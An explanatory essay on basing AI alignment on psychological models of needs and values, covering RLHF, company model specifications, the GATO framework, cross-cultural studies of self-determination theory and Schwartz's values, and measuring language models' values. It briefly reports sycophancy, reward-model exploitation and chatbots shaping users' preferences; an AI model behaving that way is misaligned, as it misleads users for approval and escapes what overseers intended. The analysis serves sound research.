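# Models of human motivation as a guide for aligning AI with the well-being of diverse populations

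## The proposal to base AI alignment on human motivation

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend and in ways that serve them. Researchers and companies disagree about the alignment target, which is what a system should serve. It could be the instructions a user types, the preferences people show, their well-being, or norms that a society has agreed on. Psychologists have long built motivation models, which are theories of the needs, values or drives behind human behaviour and how these relate to one another. Some authors now propose using such a model to guide AI alignment, hoping that people in very different societies share enough motivations for one model to serve them all.

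An example shows why someone might want to align AI with more than a user's instructions. A woman who has been lonely for months is invited to spend the evening with friends. She asks a chatbot to write them an excuse and then keep her company until she goes to bed.

Her instruction is clear, so a system that follows instructions would write the excuse and start chatting. Her desire, meaning what she consciously wants, is company without the effort of going out, and the chatbot can provide something like that too. A need is something a person must have to avoid harm or to function well, whether or not she wants it. If close ties with other people are a need, as many psychologists hold, an evening with friends would probably do her more good than an evening with the chatbot. A value is a lasting goal or principle by which a person judges what matters. If she values loyalty and thinks badly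 of people who lie to their friends, the excuse conflicts with her values more than the quiet night at home does.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which people either state or show in what they choose. A woman who accepted a friend's invitation last week but would rather talk to a chatbot tonight has two conflicting preferences. Her well-being is how well her life goes for her, and theories disagree about what that involves. If it consists in feeling good, the pleasure of the chat counts in favour of choosing the chatbot. If friendship is good for a person in itself, she seems to lose more than she gains by making that choice. Appealing to her needs doesn't settle the matter either, because she may be exhausted, and people need rest as well as friends.

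### How developers align language models now

A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That makes it fluent without making it helpful, so developers train it further, and much of this training rests on comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such judgements the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single score, r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

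P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the reward model, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because training otherwise tends to find strange answers that score well but that no rater would have liked. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on aligning AI to people's aspirations,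 describes it as the dominant technical method of alignment.

Raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, and nobody checks later how the advice worked out, so the scores record only immediate approval. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) lists sycophancy, the pursuit of approval at the expense of truth, among the well-documented risks of AI systems. A warm reply that congratulates the lonely woman on looking after herself could easily outscore one that asks about her friends. Developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result for mathematics or code, but not for advice on how to spend an evening.

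Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, then train and test the models against the document. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out OpenAI's "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from the company, developers and users. The model should follow the higher authority, but users decide most things within fixed safety limits. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It argues that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would leave it adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. So a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to defend the idea ethically. Yet OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does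 users no good. To do that, it needs some notion of benefit other than whatever the user asks for.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, goes further in that direction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and from pleasing the user. It asks Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" and to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims conflict in the case of the cancelled evening, and a model needs some idea of what a deep interest is to respect both.

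Studying people's preferences more carefully may not be enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with the system that is supposed to satisfy them. After half a year of evenings with the chatbot, the woman may sincerely prefer them. A developer who counts satisfied preferences would record a success, and could not tell whether the system had respected her choices or shaped them. *Position* adds that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate and still drive whole societies toward dysfunction. Both objections are reasons to look for a standard that does not change whenever people's wants change, and needs look like a natural candidate.

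### The Human Motivation Framework

The plainest statement of the idea comes from GATO (Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus), a volunteer project outside the universities and the large AI companies. GATO is a plan for AI safety in seven layers, from the training of single models up to treaties and global consensus. David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI and designs software for AI agents, presented it in a 2023 video. A May 2023 blog post, *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, quotes the video at length. In it, Shapiro objects to RLHF because human feedback fits models to what humans want, and wants and needs "are often very, very different".

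The project's account of needs is GATO Framework's *Human Motivation Framework*, an undated web page with no named author. Shapiro, writing online as daveshap in *Clawdbot Attacks!*, calls GATO his own framework. But the project's home page, GATO Framework's *AI Coordination Strategy*, credits hundreds of community contributors, so it is safer to treat the text as the community's. The contributors offer it as a "scientifically grounded and empirically based" model for discussion and policy, written with a view to AI systems that may become more powerful than humans. In their view, philosophy has struggled to identify fundamental values, and patterns in the evidence about behaviour give a more practical basis.

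The proposal divides human motivation into values, needs and desires. It defines values as principles and norms that people learn from culture, family and experience, and that shape their judgements about what is important or good. Needs are the essential requirements for physical, psychological and social well-being. Bodily needs include food, water and sleep, while the psychological needs are autonomy, competence and relatedness, a list taken from self-determination theory. Desires are conscious wants, which may not fit a person's needs or values and may do the person good or harm.

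The proposal's claim to serve diverse populations depends on a distinction between needs, which the contributors consider universal, and values and desires, which vary much more. The relative importance of needs and the ways of meeting them still vary with culture and circumstance, and the contributors see some recurring patterns in values, around the sharing of resources, social cohesion and hygiene. They conclude that AI systems should address the universal needs everywhere and accommodate differences in values and desires without imposing a single set on all users.

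This design is attractive, but much depends on which motives are classed as needs and which as desires. The page draws on three older theories. Maslow's hierarchy has five levels of need, self-determination theory has three needs, and William Glasser's choice theory has five, including power and fun, which are not on self-determination theory's list. The page presents all three theories without choosing between them. It describes religious communities as helping to meet needs for food, safety and belonging, but it classes meaning, purpose and connection to something greater as desires. A devout person might well call these needs, and more pressing ones than autonomy. Under the proposed division, an AI system would owe everyone support for autonomy but would only accommodate the search for God.

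The framework also describes whom people care for, using a model of "spheres of caring" that the contributors credit to the philosopher Patricia Churchland and others. In this model, concern is strongest for oneself and weakens through immediate family, the extended family and community that make up one's in-group, outsiders, and finally the population of the world. The contributors attribute this pattern to evolution. They argue that human brains have not adapted to life as one global species, so a need such as global safety may stir little feeling. They conclude that developers should build AI that fosters empathy and cooperation across communities. This conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the model, because a system that took its aims directly from human motivation as described would favour its user's relatives over strangers. The contributors want AI to counter that preference,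 which requires a moral standard that their account of human psychology does not provide.

A similar jump occurs in the list of ten "common elements" at the end of the page: peace, food security, human rights, environmental sustainability, education, healthcare, social connection, economic stability and opportunity, respect for cultural diversity, and access to technology. The contributors describe these as universally agreed upon but cite no survey to show it. Everyone needs food, but not everyone may endorse sustainable agriculture as the way to provide it. People may also disagree about reducing income inequality, which the list includes under economic stability.

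For someone who wants to build a system, the page's omissions are the larger difficulty. It gives no weights, so it doesn't rank relatedness against autonomy or a need against a deeply held value. The page does discuss conflicts between motives. One example, which resembles the lonely woman's situation, is a person torn between autonomy and the wish to stay close to others who expect something different. The page recommends introspection, self-awareness and a review of one's priorities, which is sensible advice for the person but gives a chatbot no rule to follow. It also describes no procedure for measuring a need in one user or across a population.

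It is unclear whether the framework is meant to be used in training. GATO Framework's overview of the seven layers never mentions it. The training target there is three "heuristic imperatives", to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe, which would take the place of human feedback in RLHF. The motivation framework seems to serve as a shared vocabulary for policymakers and companies, a more modest role than the one described in its opening.

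### Needs-aware AI

Proposals other than GATO also use human needs to guide AI. *On the relevance of Maslow's need theory* (2025), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, proposes Maslow's theory as a guide for creating and governing AI that promotes well-being. Watkins and Human (2022) are the most careful and promise the least. In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, they start from the frequent statement that AI should serve human needs and ask what "needs" means.

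Part of their answer concerns power. Saying "I need coffee" presents coffee as necessary and rules out alternatives, and politicians and advertisers use the word "need" for that effect. Whoever defines needs influences who gets resources. An AI system that determines a patient's needs therefore holds much more power than one that offers treatment options. Similarly, the chatbot would hold much more power if it told the lonely woman that she needs her friends than if it asked whether she would like help with a reply that leaves open the possibility of meeting next week.

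In a longer companion article, *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) describe a need as an intrinsic necessity for the well-being or well-functioning of a system, which can be a person, an organisation or a whole society. They distinguish needs from satisfiers, which are the ways of meeting them. For example, carrots, rice and pizza are satisfiers of the need for nutrition. Activities such as meeting friends can also be satisfiers. One satisfier can meet several needs, and several satisfiers can meet the same need. A shared meal both feeds people and connects them, and connection can also come from a phone call or a choir.

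The distinction between needs and satisfiers, the ways people meet them, is more useful for diverse populations than anything in the GATO text, which touches on the idea only by remarking that these ways differ between people. It allows for a universal need for company without implying that everybody needs dinner parties. It also makes the woman's case easier to analyze, because her evening with friends is one satisfier and she might have others. Whether talking to a machine could be one of them is partly a factual question that a list of needs can't answer.

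Watkins and Human write that need is a construct "that we have little understanding of or agreement on". Human and Watkins count at least five interpretations within health care alone, and report that economists and psychologists measure it quite differently. Watkins and Human cite the philosopher Stephen McLeod, who has questioned whether people can know their own needs at all. An AI system might also conclude from someone's behaviour that they are satisfying a certain need when their own experience is otherwise. Human and Watkins reject the assumption, which they find throughout the literature on human-centred AI, that developers can recognise other people's needs by talking to them or observing them. They note that development economists tried this in the poorest countries and that it went badly.

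The proponents call for a research programme to develop working definitions suited to particular uses and measures of need, which may be qualitative. They want philosophers, social workers and psychologists involved before developers' guesses become standard practice. If the effort is abandoned, they see a risk that AI will serve passing wants and meet needs only by accident. They also expect measurable needs to help balance social good against commercial pressure, but the measures this requires have yet to be developed.

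Turning a theory of motivation into a working system therefore involves several tasks. Developers must describe what moves people, using a list that holds outside the countries where psychologists drew it up. They must also justify the step from what moves people to what is good for them, since the spheres of caring show that one does not simply follow from the other. The system must infer from a few typed lines what this particular woman needs, and weigh her need for other people against her autonomy, her tiredness and her dislike of lying. Because the same model answers millions of others, who differ over how strongly a friend's invitation obliges them, its developers must combine those claims into one pattern of behaviour or find a defensible way to let the behaviour vary.

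## Theories of human needs and their evidence across countries

A list of needs can guide AI systems in every country only if people in every country have those needs, which is a factual claim that could be false. Martela (2024), in *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing*, gives criteria for judging it. Meeting a basic need should make people feel and function better in the long run, and frustrating it should harm them. Both effects should appear in all cultures and at all ages, whatever the person prefers. The condition about preference is the hardest to test, because researchers have to find people who don't care about a proposed need and show that they do worse when it isn't met.

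These criteria make universality part of the definition of a need. If friendship turned out to matter only in some countries, researchers would remove it from the list rather than call it a local need. It is therefore more useful to ask which candidates meet the criteria, and the main theories differ on that.

### Maslow, Deci and Ryan, and Max-Neef

In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), the American psychologist Abraham Maslow described five groups of needs, in order: bodily needs such as food and sleep, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, by which he meant becoming whatever one is capable of becoming. On his account, a starving person thinks and dreams about food and has little interest in friendship or respect. Once food is secure, it stops driving behaviour and the next need takes over.

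Maslow's theory was less rigid than the pyramid later writers made of it. He thought new needs emerge gradually, and he illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might have met 85% of his bodily needs, 70% of his safety needs, 50% of his love needs, 40% of his esteem needs and 10% of his need for self-actualisation. He also allowed exceptions, such as people who give up everything for an ideal. But even this looser version predicts that good company should improve well-being less for someone who is short of food than for someone who has plenty. An AI system built on it would help a user with her unpaid rent before her loneliness.

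Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed at the University of Rochester, holds that everyone needs three kinds of experience at once, rather than in sequence. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly, competence is feeling effective at what one does, and relatedness is feeling closeness and mutual care. Deci and Ryan think of these experiences as nutrients, which people need whether or not they value them. Someone who thinks little of friendship should therefore still benefit from having friends.

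Psychologists in this tradition now distinguish between low satisfaction of a need and frustration of it. Someone who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody has little relatedness. If her colleagues shut her out and she feels excluded or disliked, her need for relatedness is frustrated. The theory predicts that low satisfaction leaves people with little energy or growth, while frustration makes them defensive, unhappy and sometimes ill. For chatbot designers, this means that doing nothing for a user's friendships is a failure, but making her feel pressured or stupid is probably a worse one.

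The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef's theory of needs grew out of his work with poor communities in Latin America. In *Human Scale Development* (1991), he and his colleagues listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. They held that these are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only the satisfiers, or ways of meeting them, change. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence. The distinction between needs and satisfiers that Human and Watkins recommend to AI developers was therefore already familiar in development economics. Max-Neef ranked subsistence above the other needs but did not rank the rest.

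Max-Neef also classified satisfiers by their side effects. Breastfeeding feeds a baby and also gives it protection and affection. An overprotective family keeps a child safe at the expense of freedom and understanding. He called something a pseudo-satisfier if it only briefly seems to meet a need, as when people follow fashions to gain an identity. For the lonely woman, an evening with a chatbot could be either a satisfier of affection or a pseudo-satisfier.

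Manfred Max-Neef intended his scheme for workshops in which members of a community take the list of needs and write down what meets or blocks each one where they live. This approach is appealing for a system with users in many cultures because the list stays fixed and the users supply the contents. However, the theory is difficult to refute, since almost any practice can be said to meet some need for someone. The largest international surveys have also used other lists of needs.

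### Testing Maslow's order

Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, analysed the answers of 60,865 people in 123 countries to polls by the Gallup company. They scored six needs from short questions, most of which asked for a yes or a no:

| Need | What the questions asked about |
|---|---|
| Food and shelter | Having enough money for both over the past year, and not going hungry |
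| Safety | Feeling safe when walking alone, and not having suffered theft or assault |
| Social support and love | Having someone to count on in trouble, and feeling love the day before |
| Respect | Being treated with respect, and feeling proud of something |
| Mastery | Learning something, and having the chance to do what one does best |
| Autonomy | Choosing how to spend one's time, and feeling free in one's life |

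They compared the answers with three measures of subjective well-being: life evaluation, positive feelings and negative feelings. People placed their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best possible one, and reported whether they had experienced things like enjoyment, laughter, worry or sadness the day before.

Together, the six needs explained 13% of the variance in life evaluation (how people rated their lives) and 23% of the variance in positive feelings (how much they enjoyed the previous day). The links were similar across world regions, as one would expect if the needs were universal.

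Different needs were linked to different kinds of well-being. Life evaluation was most strongly linked to food and shelter, positive feelings to social support and respect, and negative feelings to food and shelter, respect, and autonomy. The most important need therefore depends on which kind of well-being is measured. A developer would focus more on users' friendships than on their money if the goal were for them to enjoy their days rather than to rate their lives highly.

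The results on Maslow's order were mixed. People tended to meet their basic and safety needs before the others, although this depended heavily on the country they lived in. But how much they benefited from meeting one need was largely unrelated to whether they had met the rest. People who were short of food still had a better day if they felt loved and respected. Maslow's order therefore seems to describe roughly which needs people meet first, but not which ones it benefits them to meet. It gives an AI system no reason to wait until a poor user's finances improve before helping with her loneliness.

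School data suggest the same conclusion. *Need-support facilitates well-being across cultural, economic, and political contexts* (King, Haw and Wang, 2024) used data on 535,512 pupils in 70 countries and regions from the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds that also collects information about their lives. The pupils rated whether their language teacher listened to their views, made them feel confident, and understood them. Because there was only one statement for each need, King and his co-authors combined the three ratings into a single score for need support. The score measures what pupils think their teacher does, so it is an indirect guide to whether their needs are met.

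If psychological needs mattered only once material ones were met, teaching that supports psychological needs should matter less in poorer countries. In high-income countries, pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on need support scored on average 0.17 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction. In lower-middle-income countries, the figure was 0.15. The link between need support and the sense that life has meaning was stronger in the lower-middle-income group, at 0.29 against 0.20. However, the poorest teenagers in those countries may well have left school before they could take part.

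### Whether people need what they do not want

Neither of these studies shows that a need matters to people who don't care about it. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) tested this directly. Its co-authors included Deci and Ryan, who developed the theory. Many cultural psychologists hold the rival view that people learn what to value from their society and benefit mainly from getting what they value. If that is right, autonomy should benefit people more when they value it.

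In the first of two studies, 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian students reported how far they experienced autonomy, competence and relatedness, and how important each was to them. For all three needs, the importance participants gave a need did not change the link between having it met and well-being, which the psychologists measured through self-esteem and symptoms of depression. Autonomy and competence each predicted well-being separately, with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.41. Relatedness added almost nothing once the model included the other two.

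In the second study, the psychologists asked 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how much they would like their lives to change so that they felt freer, more capable or closer to others. Again, the strength of this desire made no significant difference to how much the students benefited when a need was satisfied or suffered when it was frustrated. The model also fitted about equally well whether or not the psychologists allowed the effects to differ between the four countries.

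I would expect a defender of the rival view to raise two objections, and both have some force.

 

Almost everyone in the first study valued these needs. Average importance ratings ran from 3.9 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, so the sample had few of the indifferent people the test depends on. In the second study, students wanted more change if their needs were frustrated and less if they were satisfied. Low scores on the desire scale therefore often came from students who already had enough friends, which makes those scores weak evidence about people who have no use for friends. The groups were also small, with fewer than 150 students per country in the main analysis, so a modest difference would be easy to miss.

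Better evidence may come from people who really do play down a need. Chen and colleagues cite work by Carvallo and Gabriel showing that people with a dismissive attachment style, who avoid closeness and call it unimportant, still benefited from relatedness. They also report an exception to their own pattern from research on unconscious motives. In specific activities such as sport, people with a strong motive for achievement or affiliation gained more from competence or relatedness, although people with a weak motive also gained something. These needs probably matter to people who don't prize them, but it is less certain that they matter equally to everyone.

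The study gives firmer support to the distinction between need frustration and low need satisfaction. A statistical model that treated satisfaction and frustration as separate fitted the answers better than one that treated them as opposite ends of a scale. Need satisfaction predicted life satisfaction and vitality but did not independently predict symptoms of depression, which frustration predicted strongly. An AI company that checked only whether its product satisfied needs could therefore miss much of the harm from frustrating them.

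### What makes answers comparable between countries

All these comparisons assume that a question means the same thing in Lima as in Beijing. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. They usually test it with a model in which a person's answer to a question depends on the underlying need:

answer = τ + λ × (level of need satisfaction) + error

Here λ, the loading, is how much the answer rises with each one-point rise in satisfaction of the need, and τ, the intercept, is the expected answer when satisfaction is zero. Suppose that λ is 0.8 in two countries, but τ is 1.0 in one and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because people in the second country think it immodest to give high ratings. Two people with the same satisfaction level of 3 would then answer 3.4 and 2.9. If average satisfaction were the same in both countries, someone comparing the average answers would wrongly conclude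 that the second country was worse off. Because λ is the same in both, though, a researcher can still fairly compare how strongly satisfaction goes with happiness in the two places.

Researchers test for measurement invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in each country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings and lets researchers compare relationships between variables. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts and lets them compare averages. Under partial invariance, some questions behave differently between groups, so researchers let the values for those questions vary while holding the others equal. They can then make cautious comparisons based on the questions held equal, if there are enough of them.

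The students in Peru averaged 4.24 out of 5 for autonomy satisfaction, and those in China averaged 3.42. These scores don't show that the Chinese students had less autonomy, because Chen and colleagues established only metric invariance, which isn't enough to compare averages across countries. An AI company that used such averages to decide which countries needed more support for autonomy would be relying on an unsupported comparison.

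Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, found the same limit in data from 48,550 people in 27 European countries. The data came from the European Social Survey, which draws random samples of residents aged 15 and over and so represents ordinary adults much better than a study of students does. The loadings were roughly equal across countries but the intercepts were not, so they used alignment, a technique that searches for the settings that make the countries as comparable as possible.

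In all 27 countries, people whose needs were better satisfied reported more happiness, life satisfaction and meaning, and fewer symptoms of depression. Across the whole sample, need satisfaction correlated at 0.53 with happiness and 0.46 with life satisfaction, compared with only 0.22 and 0.24 for household income. The links varied in strength between countries, as shown by the much poorer fit of a model that forced them to be equal, but Martela and colleagues saw no country that differed greatly from the rest.

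This is good evidence for the three needs taken together, but much weaker evidence for each need separately. The survey had only two questions on autonomy, about making time for things one really wants to do and being free to decide how to live. Their reliability score was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement between the questions and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. When the team tried to estimate the effects of all three needs at once, country by country, the calculation produced no answer. A version that assumed the same effects in every country did produce estimates, but it fitted the data poorly, and only competence was associated with a sense of meaning.

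Chen and her co-authors had built a better questionnaire, with 24 questions covering the satisfaction and frustration of each need. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested it on 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. They found "partial-to-strong" invariance across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations, so people in many places distinguish the six things it asks about in much the same way. This does not show how much the needs contribute to well-being in each place. The participants were also drawn from an international survey about sex, and they may not be typical of their countries.

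Chen and colleagues began with 42 questions and removed some because they worked differently in different countries. This was sensible for a scale meant to be used across countries, but it also makes the scale more likely to find similarities between them. The results can show that people share a core experience of autonomy, but not that they share everything they mean by the word.

### The dispute over autonomy

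Two of the discarded questions had failed in China. They asked whether students had "a real say" in what they did and felt free to do things "my own way". The psychologists suspected that, in Chinese, these phrases suggest acting independently of other people. Whether autonomy means independence from others is the central question in the longest argument about self-determination theory.

Cultural psychologists such as Hazel Markus, Shinobu Kitayama and Steven Heine have argued that autonomy is an ideal of Western, and especially middle-class American, life. They suggest that people may gain little from autonomy in societies that place more weight on family and harmony. Two papers from 1999 support this view. Oishi and colleagues found that satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries. In experiments with American children,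 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that those of European descent worked hardest at tasks they had chosen themselves, while those of Asian descent worked hardest when they believed their mothers had chosen for them.

Defenders of self-determination theory reply that the critics are discussing independence, not autonomy. In the theory, autonomy means willingness, and its opposite is coercion. A daughter who follows her mother's advice because she trusts her is acting autonomously, even though she depends on her mother. A teenager can also be independent without being autonomous, if his parents force him to fend for himself. The children who worked hard for their mothers may have been entirely willing, so on this reading they were not a counterexample. Chen and colleagues point to studies of adolescents in Belgium and China that separated autonomy from independence. The studies found that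 how willingly adolescents made a decision mattered more for their well-being than whether they made it alone.

Psychologists use the term "universality without uniformity" for the view that everyone benefits from autonomy, but societies can value it to different degrees, offer different opportunities for it and satisfy the need for it in different ways. King and colleagues contrast this view with absolutism and relativism. An absolutist would expect support for psychological needs to have the same effect everywhere, while a relativist would expect it to help in some cultures and have no effect or cause harm in others.

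Their results supported the middle position. The link between need support and a sense of meaning was 0.29 in the Confucian countries and 0.28 in Africa and the Middle East, compared with 0.22 in Western Europe and 0.21 in the English-speaking countries. The link with life satisfaction was 0.16 in full democracies and 0.17 under authoritarian governments. The two exceptions were Eastern Europe, where the link with life satisfaction was not statistically significant, and East-Central Europe, where need support had no link with reading scores. The Eastern European estimate was 0.14, close to the 0.16 for Latin America, so that exception may not be meaningful.

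The test somewhat favored the middle position, though, because that position required only that effects be broadly similar, while with half a million pupils even tiny differences are enough to reject the claim that they are identical. The score also mixed autonomy with competence and relatedness, so a critic could say that pupils in Confucian countries were responding to being understood by their teacher and cared little whether she listened to their views on how to do things. The four-country student study is more useful here because it measured autonomy separately. Of the three needs, autonomy had the strongest link with life satisfaction (0.42), and allowing the links to differ between countries did not improve the model.

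Defenders of self-determination theory seem to have the better argument, but their claim is narrower than the word "autonomy" suggests. Researchers could still refute it by finding a society in which people who felt coerced did just as well as people who felt willing. The claim doesn't support the idea that people everywhere do better by deciding for themselves. If a user tells a chatbot that she will let her parents choose her university course, a system that equated autonomy with independence would encourage her to make up her own mind. Under self-determination theory, the chatbot should first find out whether she feels forced.

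### How much universality the evidence supports

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers measured needs and well-being at the same time. Happy people may find it easier to make friends and may feel freer in the same circumstances. Martela and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out, although they cite experiments in which meeting needs did affect well-being. King and colleagues also tested a model in which well-being predicts need support, and it fitted the data less well than their original model. But a happy pupil may still think better of her teacher, so they are right to list reverse causation as a limitation.

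Relying on self-report probably makes the links look stronger than they are. Someone who is in a good mood or likes to give high ratings will score well on both needs and happiness. Some of the questions also overlap. The European survey measured competence partly by asking whether people felt accomplishment from what they did, and it measured meaning by asking whether they felt that what they did was valuable and worthwhile. Because these questions are so similar, a correlation between the answers is weak evidence about human nature.

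Even taken at face value, the numbers allow only rough predictions about individuals, so a model that is informative about a population can still be a poor guide to a particular user. If needs explain 13% of the variance in life evaluation, then knowing which of the six needs a person has met reduces the typical error in guessing her rating by about 7%. For positive feelings, needs explain 23% of the variance, which reduces the error by about 12%. Crude survey questions partly explain why the predictions are rough, and better questions might improve them.

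Researchers also haven't settled which needs belong on the list. In *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, Martela and Ryan (2023) want governments to measure autonomy, competence and relatedness in national surveys. But they concede that the exact nature and number of psychological needs are open to debate, and propose clear tests for adding new ones. The concession is notable because Ryan co-founded self-determination theory, which identifies these three needs as basic.

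The best-supported claim is that, in nearly every country studied, people who feel willing, capable and close to others also say that their lives are going better. It is reasonable to think that this relationship is partly causal, and that it applies to many people who don't place a high value on these experiences. The evidence is weaker on whether the effects are equally large everywhere and on how much each need contributes by itself. It doesn't establish a fixed order of importance or show what will satisfy these needs for particular people.

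A chatbot can reasonably make the general assumptions that the lonely woman needs other people and that bullying her into going out wouldn't help her. The list of needs doesn't cover how much she thinks she owes her friends, because that depends on her values.

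## Using a theory of values to measure and steer language models

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most commonly used model of values, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality research. AI researchers like Schwartz's model because it summarizes a person's values in ten numbers, calculated from their answers to a set of questions. A language model can answer the same questions, and developers can then try to change its scores.

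### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of value by the goal behind each. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence |
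| | Power | Status and control |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Restraint, so as to keep to social norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle, roughly in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action often serves both, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Someone who takes a job for its status will probably also enjoy the success it brings, but she may have less time for her friends. In the cancelled evening example, the lonely woman's loyalty to her friends falls under benevolence and her wish for an easy night under hedonism. A woman who accepts every invitation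 out of politeness is acting on conformity, though her friends would see the same behaviour if she accepted out of loyalty.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire doesn't ask about values by name. It describes a person, for example someone who likes thinking up new ideas and doing things in an original way, and asks respondents how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. Researchers then centre the answers, which means subtracting each respondent's own average:

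priority of a value = rating of that value − the person's mean rating

*Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a short German version, explains that centring removes differences in how people use rating scales and leaves the relative importance of each value. Suppose one person rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5 over all ten values, while another rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. After centring, both score +1 for benevolence and −1 for power, so they have the same priorities. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on every value. If someone lowers one rating by 2 points and changes nothing else, the score for that value falls by 1.8 and the other nine each rise by 0.2.

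### Evidence from different countries

To test the circle, researchers calculate how strongly each value correlates with every other and have a program plot closely correlated values near each other. If the theory is right, the points should form a circle in the predicted order. Schwartz's 1994 article drew on 97 samples from 44 countries. He and his colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values, and in 2022 he and Jan Cieciuch tested the questionnaire for this refined theory in 49 cultural groups. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) cites the 2022 study among those that produced the circular pattern. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities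 in childhood* found the broad structure already present among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 from six countries.

Comparing countries' average scores is riskier, for the same reason as with need satisfaction. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews attempts to do this with a 21-question version in the European Social Survey. Researchers could tell only seven values apart and had to merge some neighbouring ones. Even for those seven, they did not find the scalar invariance that comparing averages requires.

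Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much value priorities differ between countries and how much people within a country share them, using three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values related to autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high everywhere, which fits self-determination theory well.

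A value can distinguish cultures only if people within a country agree about it and countries differ. Fischer and Schwartz found that pattern only for conformity, so for most values a person's nationality is a weak guide to their priorities. A chatbot that assumed every user in a country had the national average profile would misjudge many of them.

### Turning a model's answers into a profile

Researchers measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire or a set of short scenarios. They convert its answers into a value vector, which has one number for each of the ten values, and compare it with the profile of a person or population, or with a chosen target profile.

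In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions on religion, politics, economics and society from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They set each question against 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. They report about 31.8 million queries in total, although these figures multiply to only about 16 million.

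The score for each value is a weighted sum over the questions:

score = Σ w(q) × (the model's average answer to question q)

The weight w(q) is +1 if agreeing with the question expresses the value, −1 if agreeing opposes it, and 0 if the question is unrelated to the value. A question about whether children should learn obedience might have a weight of +1 for conformity and −1 for self-direction.

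Zhang and colleagues compared the results with those of about 95,000 people. The models' answers varied little, and 11 of the 21 leading models varied less than the population of any country in the survey. Most models were also further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. About 92% of that gap came from a difference in average position, and the rest from a difference in spread.

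This striking result may not reflect a difference in priorities. The published formula doesn't centre the answers, so a model that gave high ratings to almost everything could end up far from most people even if it ranked the ten values exactly as they do. Questions with negative weights would cancel some of this effect, but only for the values that have enough of them. The World Values Survey also wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers matched questions to values. They sort people into five types and describe the largest, the "Curious Idealist", as high in stimulation and self-direction, but their table of each type's dominant values lists power, universalism and conformity for it.

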